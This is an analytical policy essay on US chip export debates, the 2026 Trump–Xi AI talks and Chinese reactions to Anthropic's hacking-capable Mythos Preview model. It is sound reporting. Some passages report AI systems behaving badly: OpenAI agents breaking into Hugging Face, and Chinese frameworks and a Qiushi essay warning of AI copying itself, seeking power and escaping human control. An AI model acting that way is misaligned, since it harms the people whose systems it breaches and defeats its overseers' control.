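Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open models, released a model on Huawei's chips first. Patel didn't see why, since anyone can adapt an open model to run on other chips, and Nvidia has excellent engineers to do it.

Huang answered that most users never do this work. A customer in the Middle East or a developing country will want a model that works well from the start, and will buy the chips it was tuned for. This is a better argument than the one about Chinese laboratories, because these customers have fewer engineers and nobody is paying them to switch. If Chinese open models are popular and run best on Huawei's chips, Huawei will have an advantage in selling to these customers.

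Patel argued that Huawei's exports, made with an older manufacturing process, would have to compete with Nvidia's newest products. Huang replied that Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform 50 times as well as its earlier Hopper chips, though their transistors are only about 75% better, so most of the gain came from design and software. This shows that an older process doesn't necessarily make a chip uncompetitive. But the engineers who achieved that gain work for Nvidia, which is a reason to expect the company to do well abroad even if it sells nothing in China.

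Huawei also needs chips to export. As long as it can't meet demand at home, American chip sales in China are more likely to free Chinese chips for export, as Anthropic argues, than to hold Huawei back abroad.

Selling chips to China is only one way to keep open models on American hardware. One reader of Mowshowitz's post observed that the United States could take the lead in open models if a single top American lab released one of its good models. Nvidia also publishes open models, and Huang told Stratechery that somebody has to. American open models would compete for the same customers abroad without adding to China's stock of chips. They would have to be less capable at hacking than Mythos, because an open release would give that ability to attackers everywhere.

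Kantrowitz argues that exporting Nvidia's chips makes AI models more likely to reflect American values. He considers this a stronger argument than Huang felt free to make, but it seems weaker to me than Huang's own argument about standards.

Huang says Chinese developers already build their open models on Nvidia's chips, and those developers still decide what the models will and won't output.

Huang expects defenders to have thousands of AI agents watch over each powerful one, and he says the start-ups building these security systems need open models, many of which come from China. Open models do help defenders, but attackers can download them too. Project Glasswing avoids this problem by choosing who gets access.

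### The telecommunications precedent

Huang cites telecommunications as a precedent. He told Patel that policies like the ones Patel was defending had driven the American industry out of most of the world, "to the point where we don't control our own telecommunications anymore". By December he was making the same argument about 5G. EconoTimes quotes him as telling House members that America must not repeat that mistake and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

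Huang didn't tell Patel which policies he meant. The United States had lost its big makers of mobile-network equipment before 5G arrived. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. Both had sold equipment in China while Huawei was growing there. This history supports Huang's fear that a Chinese company can use a huge home market to become a supplier to the world. It supports his remedy much less, because competition from American companies inside China did not stop Huawei.

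### One layer of the industry for another

Huang describes AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He wants America to win every layer but considers applications the most important, because the countries that use AI most will gain most from it. He asked Patel why the chip layer should lose an entire market to benefit the model layer or, as he also put it, "for the benefit of one company".

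A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post partly accepted this argument, because export controls do hurt Nvidia and help American model developers. Mowshowitz rejects it because he thinks it hardly matters whose chips a model runs on. Patel was worried about break-ins, and the victims would include hospitals, banks and power companies, which are not part of any layer of the AI industry. Protecting them is a different aim from helping Anthropic, even if the same policy does both.

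For now, the loss to the chip layer is also smaller than "an entire market" suggests. "We have a shortage of GPUs," Huang told Patel, so an AI chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to another buyer. He expects supply bottlenecks to last no more than two or three years. After that, losing Chinese orders would cost Nvidia substantial revenue, and developers who had spent those years on Huawei's chips might not come back. That risk is the most persuasive commercial reason for keeping a foothold in China, but it would justify only modest sales, not as many chips as Chinese buyers want.

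The shortage also complicates Huang's promise to put Americans first. He said that Nvidia gives American laboratories the first chance to buy its newest chips and invests in those that lack the money. He also said that it generally fills orders first in, first out, once a customer's data centre is ready. These practices conflict whenever a Chinese order arrives before an American one. The January licensing rule gives priority to the American buyer, so Huang's promise depends partly on regulation.

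### Whether Huang accepted the security cost

Near the end of the argument, Patel asked Huang directly whether, benefits aside, he acknowledged that sending China compute had a potential cost. Huang began, "I'll also tell you the potential cost", and then described the cost of not selling.

Kantrowitz concluded that Huang had refused to consider that better chips could improve China's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Huang never accepted Patel's description of the downside of selling chips, but he conceded most of the points behind it. He agreed that Nvidia's sales would give China compute and that it would be bad for a Chinese company to reach the next Mythos first. He also wanted the United States to have more compute than anyone else, which makes sense only if having more compute matters.

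Huang also asked Patel to concede that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". Patel at first refused, because the chips might support cyberattacks. But he later said that the sales had a potential benefit and a potential harm, and that the question was whether the benefit outweighed the harm, a framing Huang never used.

To address the danger, Huang proposed dialogue with China about how people should not use AI, and a continued American lead. He said the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, while Patel estimated that it has ten times as much as China. If Huang's figure were right, each shipment would reduce the American lead more than Patel's figure implies.

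### What he told the Senate in December

On 3 December 2026, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on export controls and chip smuggling. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, set out three principles:

- The world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.
- America should always get the most advanced chips first, and be able to get more of them than any other country.
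- Open models are important to America's freedom to innovate, and can help researchers examine AI and make it safer.

Huang had raised all three in the April interview, but this time he left out most of the reasoning behind them. He did not mention Huawei, the lost Chinese market or the five layers, and he did not ask to sell anything to China. He also left out one reason he had given in April for valuing open models, which was that Chinese developers contribute so many of them.

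He wrote much more about compliance. The government sets policy, he said, and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully, whatever the outcome. He also admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. He came closest to Patel's point in a sentence calling export compliance "essential to protecting national security". That implies that some chips would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it leaves open whether the government should restrict the H200.

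Huang had not changed his mind about chip sales. In written remarks to House members two days earlier, he argued that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, ABC News reported. He accepted that national security requires some boundaries, but wrote that within them America is stronger when its companies "compete — and win". *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today* (Alois, 2026) shows that the first principle was the same in both statements. Huang therefore seems to have changed only his emphasis for a hostile Senate hearing.

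Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang on whether Nvidia, in its licence applications, had played down the risk of Chinese military access. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang defended the company's position that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Even if he is right, a commercial laboratory could use Nvidia's chips to build a model that state hackers later run on Chinese chips.

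## The case for talks with Beijing, and what Trump and Xi have said about AI guardrails

Huang also told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should discuss what AI should not be used for. Before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, several American policy writers urged the two governments to hold their own talks, and many of them cited Mythos Preview. Support for talks is compatible with either position on chip exports, since Huang would sell China more chips and some other supporters would sell it fewer.

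Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September their governments announced in writing that they would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Trump has spoken of "guardrails", apparently meaning shared limits or safety measures, but he has not defined the word.

### Why rivals might talk

The case for talks starts with shared software. Chinese and American companies run many of the same programs, including Linux, so a flaw in one exposes companies in both countries. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published the day before the Beijing summit, predicts that Chinese models will soon match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It adds that people can misuse a model to cause harm anywhere, whichever country built it.

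The effects of a cyberattack would also cross borders. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who compare the global effects of a cyberattack that halted much of Chinese manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic. That may be an exaggeration, since engineers can usually restart a factory within weeks. But American companies depend on Chinese suppliers, so a successful attack on China would also do the United States some harm.

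Both governments have reason to fear what criminals or terrorists could do with such a model. In the Brookings podcast *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the China scholar Kyle Chan called this an area where their interests overlap. His examples were a group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure and a "lone wolf" who tries to develop a new bioweapon. Chinese safeguards therefore matter to Americans. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

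The US and China need not trust each other on other subjects to hold talks on these. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) takes up an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who proposes "parallel" discussions and actions. Each government would tell the other how it tests models and what it does about the risks, then do what it thinks best. Neither would make its own safety measures conditional on the other's, so neither would lose much if the other cheated.

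MacCarthy and Schonander cite a precedent from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They write that each side favoured this for its own reasons, and that the two sides had to negotiate only when and where to announce it.

An arrangement of this kind avoids the problem of trust but limits what the talks can achieve. If each government does only what it thinks best, talks can change its behaviour only if it learns something new from them. Sharing knowledge could be valuable where one side has more experience, for example in testing a model's hacking ability before release, but it can't restrain a government that already understands a risk and chooses to take it.

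### The objections

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told the news site Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner", and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. But another Democratic senator, the former diplomat Andy Kim, was open to talks, though he wanted to see the details. The Republican James Lankford supported talks.

Delegates could exchange testing methods without handing over a model, which answers part of Blumenthal's objection. The objection is stronger in cybersecurity than in other fields, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a test network would also help an attacker. Experts could withhold those accounts and discuss only how to run the tests, but then they would learn less from each other.

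Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should be more ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". They reply that this would be something like an arms-control negotiation, and that the two governments don't trust each other enough for one. Limits on releasing models might come later, after years of smaller exchanges.

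McGuire's version would do more if it worked, because it would bind a developer who knew the danger and wanted to go ahead anyway. But each side would need a way to verify the other's compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander mention that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspections and exchanges of missile data. This shows that enemies can cooperate on technical matters, but limits on AI would be harder to verify because a trained model is easier to copy and hide than a missile.

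McGuire also wants tighter export controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible, and says the controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects them to undermine that cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander, like McGuire, would keep chips off the agenda. They also say Washington should not use the safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, a condition McGuire might find harder to accept. If American officials tightened chip controls and also asked for constraints on Chinese AI development, Beijing could reasonably see both as parts of the same policy.

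Jonathan Czin, a Brookings scholar who worked on the National Security Council staff, worries about the opposite effect, that diplomacy will weaken export controls. He was talking about the whole relationship, not just AI. At the May summit both governments adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability", which Czin calls a trap because Beijing can accuse Washington of breaking the agreement if it later imposes new controls. He also expected Xi's planned September visit to make American officials reluctant to act in the months before it.

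As of November, diplomacy was not preventing new controls. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The measures covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The two leaders still met and talked about AI, which counts against Ding's prediction as well as Czin's, but only slightly, because a meeting between leaders is much easier to keep going than technical cooperation.

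Another difficulty is choosing who attends. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but MacCarthy and Schonander say the delegations were mismatched. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation include both senior officials and people who understand the technology.

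China has its own complaint about access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the model. The industry analyst Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it out of the talks. Washington is asking Beijing to help contain a danger while an American company withholds one of the best tools for defending against it. Chinese users still benefit when Glasswing members fix widely used software such as Linux, because anyone can install the public patches.

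### Beijing, May 2026: what Bessent and Trump said

On 14 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the first detailed account of the talks. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

Bessent said the discussions were possible "because we are in the lead", and that he didn't think they would be happening if China were as far ahead. The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026), an AFP report, adds that he wanted to use "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world". If he is right that the American lead brought Beijing into the talks, chip controls that preserve the lead also help diplomacy. But China was unlikely to accept a protocol on Bessent's terms, and its officials described the talks differently.

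Trump took questions from reporters on the flight home the next day. Senate Democrats published a transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 5.15.26* (2026). The Office of the Federal Register's official record, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026), lists AI and semiconductors among its subjects.

A reporter asked Trump what he wanted to get done on AI. He said America was leading by a lot, that China was second and "very strong", and that "we talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind of guardrails, he replied, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." He praised what AI could do for medicine and the military, but said it also had "some drawbacks". He then said, "we probably will. We're going to work together."

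When the reporter suggested that the guardrails might cover "biological, nuclear, cyber," Trump answered, "Could be, yeah. Could be." Asked whether he and Xi had specifically discussed those risks, he said they had discussed almost everything except reducing tariffs.

Trump confirmed that guardrails had come up and that the two countries might cooperate on them. He himself did not name any risk or measure. His exact words may not be a reliable guide to the conversation with Xi, because he contradicted himself about whether Nvidia's H200 chip had come up, first saying that it had not and a few sentences later that it had.

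Trump was more forthcoming about hacking. When asked, he said he had raised Chinese cyberattacks on the United States with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," he said. When a reporter asked about Chinese code planted in American infrastructure for use in a conflict, Trump called it "very possible" and said the United States was doing things to China as well.

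Bessent's protocol would not have covered any of this, since it concerned only non-state actors. Patel and Amodei mainly feared that the Chinese state would use a model like Mythos Preview. Even a successful agreement against criminals would not address that fear, so it can't replace chip controls or better defences.

An agreement against criminals would have another large gap. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all Chinese models are open and that users can change them without the developer's knowledge. If a Chinese developer released a Mythos-level model openly, criminals could have it the same day. They still advise Washington not to press Beijing to restrict open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry, and because the Trump administration encourages American developers to release open models too. They suggest that experts from both countries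 work on making open models more secure, which they call an unsolved technical problem. Until someone solves it, the talks would not address what is probably the easiest way for non-state actors to get such a model.

### What the governments wrote down in May

The two governments signed nothing on AI in Beijing, and TIME's *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reported no agreement on it. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that the summit also ended without a schedule or a working group, although officials were considering regular talks on AI risk.

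The White House's fact sheet on the meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, farm goods, rare earths, Iran, North Korea and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The omission is notable because Trump had talked about guardrails two days earlier.

China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, after a state television reporter asked about it. According to the foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, Guo said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". He called the countries "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together, but did not mention guardrails, non-state actors or American values.

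The two governments' accounts of the summit also differed on subjects other than AI. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found that the Chinese side left out rare earths, which the White House had highlighted, and that the White House left out Taiwan, which Beijing called the most important issue between them. Ryan Hass of Brookings said that governments used to negotiate joint statements word by word, and later issued separate but coordinated fact sheets. After this summit, he said, the accounts were "just separate". AI's absence from the American fact sheet is therefore weak evidence that Washington had lost interest, but in May only China put the agreement to talk in an official text.

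Some reports went further than either government. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) said on 15 May that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. CNBC wrote that they had "unveiled a protocol", though Bessent had said they were going to set one up. MLex may have heard about a private understanding, but its report does not establish that there was a formal AI safety pact. The two governments agreed to talk, and Trump said they might work together on guardrails.

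### Whether Mythos put AI on the agenda

In their July article, MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's 7 April announcement the turning point for efforts to restart official talks. Chan also gave "the advent of Mythos" as a reason the time was right on the American side, and said that Chinese concern about AI risks had grown too. All three are outside analysts, however, and MacCarthy and Schonander had themselves used the model to argue for talks.

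The best official evidence comes from Bessent's interview on 14 May, in which he discussed both Mythos and the protocol, according to the Reuters reporter Lawder. Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI, and said that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they patched their software. So he was arranging talks with China while also dealing with the flaws that Mythos had exposed. He wanted the protocol to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, and government officials feared the same danger from Mythos.

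This makes it likely that Mythos added urgency in Washington, but it does not show that Mythos caused the talks. Lawder and CNBC both mentioned Mythos as background to the talks, but neither quoted Bessent giving it as the reason for them. Trump did not name Mythos in his answers about AI, and neither did the Chinese spokesman.

US–China talks on AI also predate Mythos. Experts from the two countries have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, and officials met in Geneva in 2024. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report from before the summit, in which administration sources said the two countries needed channels of communication to avoid accidental conflicts. That reason for talks would have applied without Mythos. AI was already on the agenda, and Mythos probably moved it up. Nothing on the public record shows that Trump and Xi discussed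 the model itself.

### Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

Four months passed before the dialogue took shape. In July, anonymous sources told Reuters that the two countries would hold talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Quartz (2026) relayed that Bessent would lead the American side and that the dates, participants and agenda were still unsettled. One person quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) expected a first meeting to produce little more than agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. On the eve of the visit, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that trade in the H200 chips Washington had licensed had also stalled.

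Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. He focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side also proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

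This time both governments published the result, and their texts nearly match. The White House fact sheet says the two countries "established" a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and agreed to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items, with the next exchange in November.

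The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions one after the other, and this is the most obvious difference between them. After the two governments' separate accounts in May, their agreement on substance here is the best evidence in the record that they had settled something.

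They had settled few details. Berkowitz writes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The texts do not specify, for example, whether Washington would have to warn Beijing if criminals used a stolen American model to break into Chinese banks, or how much it would reveal about the model. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. The two have a similar purpose, but a nuclear launch is easy to recognise as an emergency, whereas a company may need weeks to work out who has broken into its network and whether AI was involved.

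The channel shows that MacCarthy and Schonander were a little too pessimistic. Two months earlier, Triolo had suggested that the dialogue could create a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines for subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. The governments then agreed to the beginnings of such a mechanism, but without the red lines.

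American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control.

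CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts told CBS News that the working groups were still useful because they might keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In an emergency, the memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, since a cyberattack on military systems would probably concern the armed forces first.

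### Shenzhen, November 2026: guardrails again, and humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm, hour-long meeting. The meeting followed the new American chip restrictions and Jensen Huang's abrupt resignation as Nvidia's chief executive.

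The leaders again described AI differently. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed regulation because it could hamper innovation. These positions don't strictly conflict, because two countries can agree on safety measures without accepting global regulation, but neither leader said what those measures would be.

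BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but that he did not define it. The headline resembles MLex's in May and warrants the same caution.

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

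Bessent's three descriptions of the agreement differ in scope. The first covers "any military decisions". He then said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. Under the first version, a ship's defences would not be allowed to shoot down a missile automatically. The other two would probably allow that, and would also allow many smaller autonomous attacks, depending on what counts as major. Bessent also did not say whether military decisions include cyber operations, where AI agents can already carry out a long series of steps by themselves. This was the most important detail to settle in an agreement that might restrain the use of a model like Mythos Preview.

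The evidence that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of military AI comes mostly from Bessent. AsiaOne bases its report on his CNBC interview. Xi's call for human control is compatible with such an agreement but much more general, and could refer to civilian models as easily as to weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but both leaders affirmed it.

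In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. He had made much the same argument in May. After six months of diplomacy, the administration evidently still believed it should rely mainly on staying ahead, with talks as a supplement.

### What has come of the promises

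The September announcements called for an AI exchange in November. AsiaOne's report on Shenzhen gives no date, participants or results for one, so it is unclear whether officials held a separate session or counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. The report also does not describe the incident channel as working. In September, according to both announcements, the countries had only agreed to establish it.

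The same diplomacy also produced a Board of Trade, which has moved faster. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in May, and Ng reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry publicly confirmed its first meeting, held by video on 13 November. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told her that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to build trust. Starting there makes diplomatic sense, but it is slow for cybersecurity given how soon Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview.

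Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the issues left for that meeting.

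## How Chinese analysts, companies and officials responded to Mythos

The Chinese technology press had been arguing about Mythos Preview for more than a month when China confirmed in May that it would hold AI talks with Washington. China's spokesman did not mention the model in the announcement. In September, China's minister of state security cited Mythos in print as a sign of new dangers to the country's infrastructure.

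Chinese bloggers and columnists speak for themselves, and company founders often have something to sell. Statements from ministers, regulators and Communist Party journals are a much better guide to what the government might do.

### The technology press and the security industry

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated a selection of Chinese reactions from April and found slightly grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting Anthropic's claims about the model. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and some people there call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Amodei's views, but it is popular with Chinese programmers.

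Some commentators approved of the restricted release. A pseudonymous op-ed writer in GeekPark, a technology outlet for entrepreneurs, argued that disclosing the threat would push defenders to act, while distributing the capability could set off a catastrophe. A security researcher identified by the pseudonym Wen'an told X.PIN, a consumer technology outlet, that the published flaws would not yet let anyone empty people's Alipay accounts. Wen'an worried more that people with no skill would soon be able to mount serious attacks, and thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first.

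China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC thought Project Glasswing would leave China exposed. Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government offices run much of the same open-source software as their American counterparts. Glasswing members can use Mythos to find flaws in that software and repair their systems quickly. Chinese companies have to find and patch the flaws themselves, which costs more and leaves their systems open to attack for longer. The analysts also expected Chinese security products to fall further behind.

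IDC overstates the problem for software such as Linux, whose patches are public. Chinese companies learn of the flaws later than Glasswing members, but so does everyone else outside the programme. IDC's argument is stronger for software that only Chinese organisations use. American intelligence agencies have good reason to look for flaws they can exploit in a Chinese operating system, and Glasswing members have little reason to find and fix them.

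A writer for Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary that writes for company founders, was suspicious of Anthropic's motives. The writer imagined Amodei warning companies that "evil nations" were close behind, then offering Mythos's protection to those that paid and shared Anthropic's values. Selling models makes money, the writer said, but "collecting protection money makes money too". Cyber Zen Heart, a well-known technology account, accepted that Anthropic had real safety concerns but thought restricting Mythos also helped the company introduce a more expensive class of model and control who could buy it.

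Anthropic charges Glasswing members once their credits run out, so it has a commercial interest in the programme. But the comparison with protection money leaves out everyone who installs the resulting patches without paying.

Founder Park also worried about companies whose models trail the leaders. These companies can study and distil the best American models only while American developers sell access. If Anthropic and its rivals kept their best models private, other developers would find it harder even to learn how those models solve problems.

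This has only partly happened. A Chinese laboratory that gained access to Claude Fable 5, the broadly available model, could not use it for dual-use cyber work but could still learn from its general programming ability, which can lead to hacking skill.

Restrictions on American models have also given Chinese developers a chance to win users. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents in July. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the work.

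### Zhou Hongyi's case for a Chinese Mythos

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, argued that China must have its own Mythos in a speech on 24 June 2026. He was speaking at ISC.AI, an industry conference in Beijing. Sina published the Chinese text as *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026).

Zhou said the security industry had depended for 30 years on flaws being hard to find. A good zero-day could sell for millions of dollars because few people had the talent to find one. He said Mythos can find a valuable flaw for less than $1,000 in computing costs. Even if an AI hacker succeeds only 60% or 70% as often as a human expert, its owner can run a huge number of copies.

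He concluded that the ability to keep finding flaws now matters more than any particular flaw, since a rival cannot know which ones the other side has found. He expected the United States to use Mythos first to repair its own systems and then, when necessary, as a weapon. He said American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese software, while Chinese companies were not allowed any access to the model.

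Zhou called this a second period of "one-way transparency". In the first, foreign hackers hid undetected inside Chinese networks, a problem he said 360 had spent 20 years solving.

He called for an equivalent Chinese capability, both to find flaws at home and to deter attacks. He described Mythos as a "cyber nuclear weapon". The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him, in translation, as saying such a weapon "must not be left solely in the hands of others".

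Zhou had a commercial interest in this argument. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) notes that he used the speech to promote his company's solution. On the same day, 360 launched Tu Long Feng, a system of AI agents that searches for flaws, and Yi Tian Zhen, which automates defence. It also started a security alliance, resembling Anthropic's Glasswing, with Chinese makers of chips, operating systems, databases and cloud services, including Phytium and Kylin.

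The products do not include a model as capable as Mythos. Zhou estimated that the best Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind the best Western ones. 360 tries to make up the difference by combining available models with automated tools and its own security expertise. Zhou said Tu Long Feng had found 3,432 flaws, but The Decoder points out that no independent tests were available to check his claims. Anthropic's early claims were also hard to check, but the British AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview.

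Zhou argues for defence on much the same grounds as Anthropic does for Glasswing, and his argument doesn't depend on his comparison with nuclear weapons. China has a lot of software that foreign defenders will not check, so it needs a good way to check that software itself, though it doesn't follow that 360 should do the checking.

### What ministers and regulators said

Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence service and secret police, published an article on 13 September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of flaws and link them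 into attacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also did not discuss Chinese hacking, although Anthropic had reported days earlier that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to search for flaws and had found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group evidently had access to Anthropic's other models even though Chinese companies were excluded from Glasswing.

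Hacking was one of six risks Chen listed. He began with threats to "political security", such as rumours and divisive material that hostile forces produce with AI. He also complained about American technology controls and "closed-source ecosystems". His article therefore supports two of the arguments from April, that Mythos threatens Chinese systems and that exclusion from American technology is harmful in itself.

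The regulator has worried about a different danger, that people will lose control of AI. At a press conference on 1 September, one of its officials, Wang Lihong, listed five AI risks. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that they included "technological hegemony" and extreme loss of control as models suddenly become more capable.

This concern is older than Mythos. The Straits Times traces it to a September 2024 safety framework, overseen by the regulator, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which said that developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The regulator published another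 version of the framework the day after Chen's article. This version warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

Chinese officials have expressed fears both that Americans will use Mythos against China and that nobody will be able to control such a model. The first fear gives Beijing a reason to build an equivalent quickly, while the second gives it a reason to move carefully. Officials have not said which should take priority.

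The frameworks are guidance without the force of law. China does not yet have broader AI legislation, but in August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that the country was accelerating its research into it. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen also wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks set up quickly.

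### The Qiushi essay

The strongest Chinese warning came in an essay about the difficulties of governing AI internationally, published under the byline Qing Yuan in the 16 November issue of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and could even threaten human survival.

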